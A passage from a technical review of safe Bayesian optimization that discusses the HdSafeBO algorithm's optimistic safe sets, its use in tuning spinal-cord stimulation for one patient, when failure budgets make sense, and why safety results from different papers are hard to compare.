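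Doubling the budget to 20 brought little further benefit. Even with a budget of zero, VABO was faster than the safe method, so part of its advantage came from choosing better tests rather than from accepting violations. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to the safe method using many evaluations to enlarge its safe set.

### Optimistic safe sets for many parameters

With hundreds of parameters, a pessimistic safe set may never grow beyond the seed. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, therefore reverse the safety test. Their algorithm, HdSafeBO, accepts a setting if its optimistic bound, μ + βσ, is at least zero. It works as follows:

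1. It maps the settings to a space with fewer dimensions, using a mapping that approximately preserves distances, so the GP's predictions change little.
2. It draws a box around the best safe setting found so far and keeps the settings in the box that pass the optimistic test.
3. It draws random functions from the GP for the objective and tests the settings where they are highest.
4. It doubles the width of the box after several improvements in a row, and halves it after several rounds that brought no improvement or an unsafe result.

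The optimistic test excludes only settings that are very likely to be unsafe. Wei and colleagues used β = 2 throughout, so a setting can pass with as little as a 2.3% chance of being safe, which makes their guarantee for each step very weak. To guarantee a more than 50% chance of safety, the algorithm has to return to the pessimistic bound.

They also prove a bound on the expected summed severity after T evaluations:

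(1 − α) √(C T b γ).

Here α is the guaranteed probability of safety at each step, C depends on the noise, b grows with the logarithm of T and of the number of candidate settings, and γ is the maximum information gain. If γ grows slowly, the average severity per evaluation tends to zero. But at β = 2, α is at most 0.023, so the factor 1 − α hardly reduces the bound. In many dimensions, evaluations may be too far apart for one result to help predict another. If so, γ grows in proportion to T, and for 500 evaluations and δ = 0.05 the bound on the average violation per evaluation exceeds ten prior standard deviations.

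HdSafeBO's results are much better than the bound. On random functions with 1,000 parameters, of which 40 mattered, 81% of its evaluations were safe, compared with 77% to 78% for five other methods. Its summed severity was 27, compared with 37 to 40 for the others, and it found better settings. SafeOpt could not expand its safe set.

The difference in safety is smaller than it sounds because most settings were safe. If the functions had a prior variance of 1, about 77% of randomly chosen settings would satisfy the safety limit of −0.75, so the other methods were about as safe as random choice. If the scores cover all 500 evaluations, including the 200 initial ones, about 84% of the settings HdSafeBO itself chose were safe.

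In a second test, a simulated hand with 55 muscles had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. The mapping reduced the controller's 3,575 parameters to 325. The constraint limited how fast a dropped bottle could land. HdSafeBO learned the task with fewer unsafe evaluations than the other methods. Changing β from 0 to 16 made little difference, although nearly every controller setting should pass the optimistic test at β = 16. This suggests that the safety came mostly from searching near settings already known to be safe.

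Wei and colleagues then used HdSafeBO to choose stimulation patterns for one paraplegic patient with electrodes implanted at the spinal cord. They started from 132 trials of patterns in common clinical use and ran 504 more over a month. The algorithm chose the patterns for 441 of these, and the therapist chose the rest. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. Three of the algorithm's patterns were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none caused pain or injury.

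Three unsafe choices in 441 is a rate of 0.7%, far below what the guarantee allows. However, therapists supervised every trial, and the researchers had restricted the search to patterns consistent with clinical experience. The researchers warn that the algorithm's optimism may lead to more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

### When a violation is worth its cost

Risking a violation is worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs the harm. In the earlier example, crossing a safe stretch of the machine axis took about 22 tests with a lengthscale of 0.1 and 8 with a lengthscale of 0.3. If using the longer lengthscale causes one violation, it still saves time as long as recovery takes less time than the 14 or so tests avoided.

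Marco and colleagues give a pole falling over on a cart as an example of a tolerable failure, because a person can reset it in about a minute. In another of their test problems, a neural network that turns out to exceed its memory limit wastes only the time spent training it. Avery and colleagues control the trade-off through the loss they permit relative to standard care. As they permitted more loss, their search fell back on standard care less often and found better settings.

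A failure budget is unsuitable when a single failure could injure someone or destroy the machine. No number of saved tests makes up for an injury, and a destroyed machine ends the search, so the rest of the budget can't be used. In these cases the engineer needs a pessimistic safe set or a reliable way to interrupt a test. A severity budget is also unsuitable if damage begins suddenly at the limit, because it counts a small excess as nearly harmless.

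### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

Stenger and colleagues report that researchers in control and robotics often test their methods on individual case studies, and that realistic public benchmarks are scarce. A method may then do well because its kernel happens to suit the one problem chosen. To start a shared collection, they published TuneControl, which has 34 variants of two tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and controlling the levels in connected tanks). Their benchmarking advice focuses on optimisation without constraints. On safety, they say only that the number of violations can be informative. They also call for a common classification of what "safe" means, from strict guarantees to merely cautious exploration.

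The difficulty of staying safe also varies between papers. Tokmak and colleagues set the safety limit in one synthetic test so that 60% of settings were safe. Fiedler and colleagues set theirs 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average, which makes about 58% of settings safe if the function's values are roughly normally distributed. In the HdSafeBO test, probably 77% were safe, so a method with 75% safe evaluations would do worse than random choice there but much better than random choice in the other two tests.

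SafeOpt is a common baseline, but papers use different versions and settings, and its violation rate depends largely on those choices. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) ran SafeOpt with β = 2 and the correct hyperparameters, and switched to a line-search version for problems with more than three parameters. Other papers ran SafeOpt with a wrong lengthscale or a guessed norm bound.

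The median number of violations per run can also hide unsafe runs. Stenger and colleagues recommend reporting medians for performance, because a few very bad runs can distort an average, but for safety the runs with violations are the ones that matter. On one randomly generated function that Fiedler and colleagues tested, SafeOpt with β = 2 broke the constraint in 29% of runs, yet the median number of violations was zero.

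To compare two priors fairly, an engineer has to test both on the same tasks, with the same safe seeds and number of evaluations, and put equal effort into tuning each method. Reporting the share of randomly chosen settings that are safe, and how far each unsafe evaluation exceeded the safety limit, would let readers calculate the measure that suits their machine.
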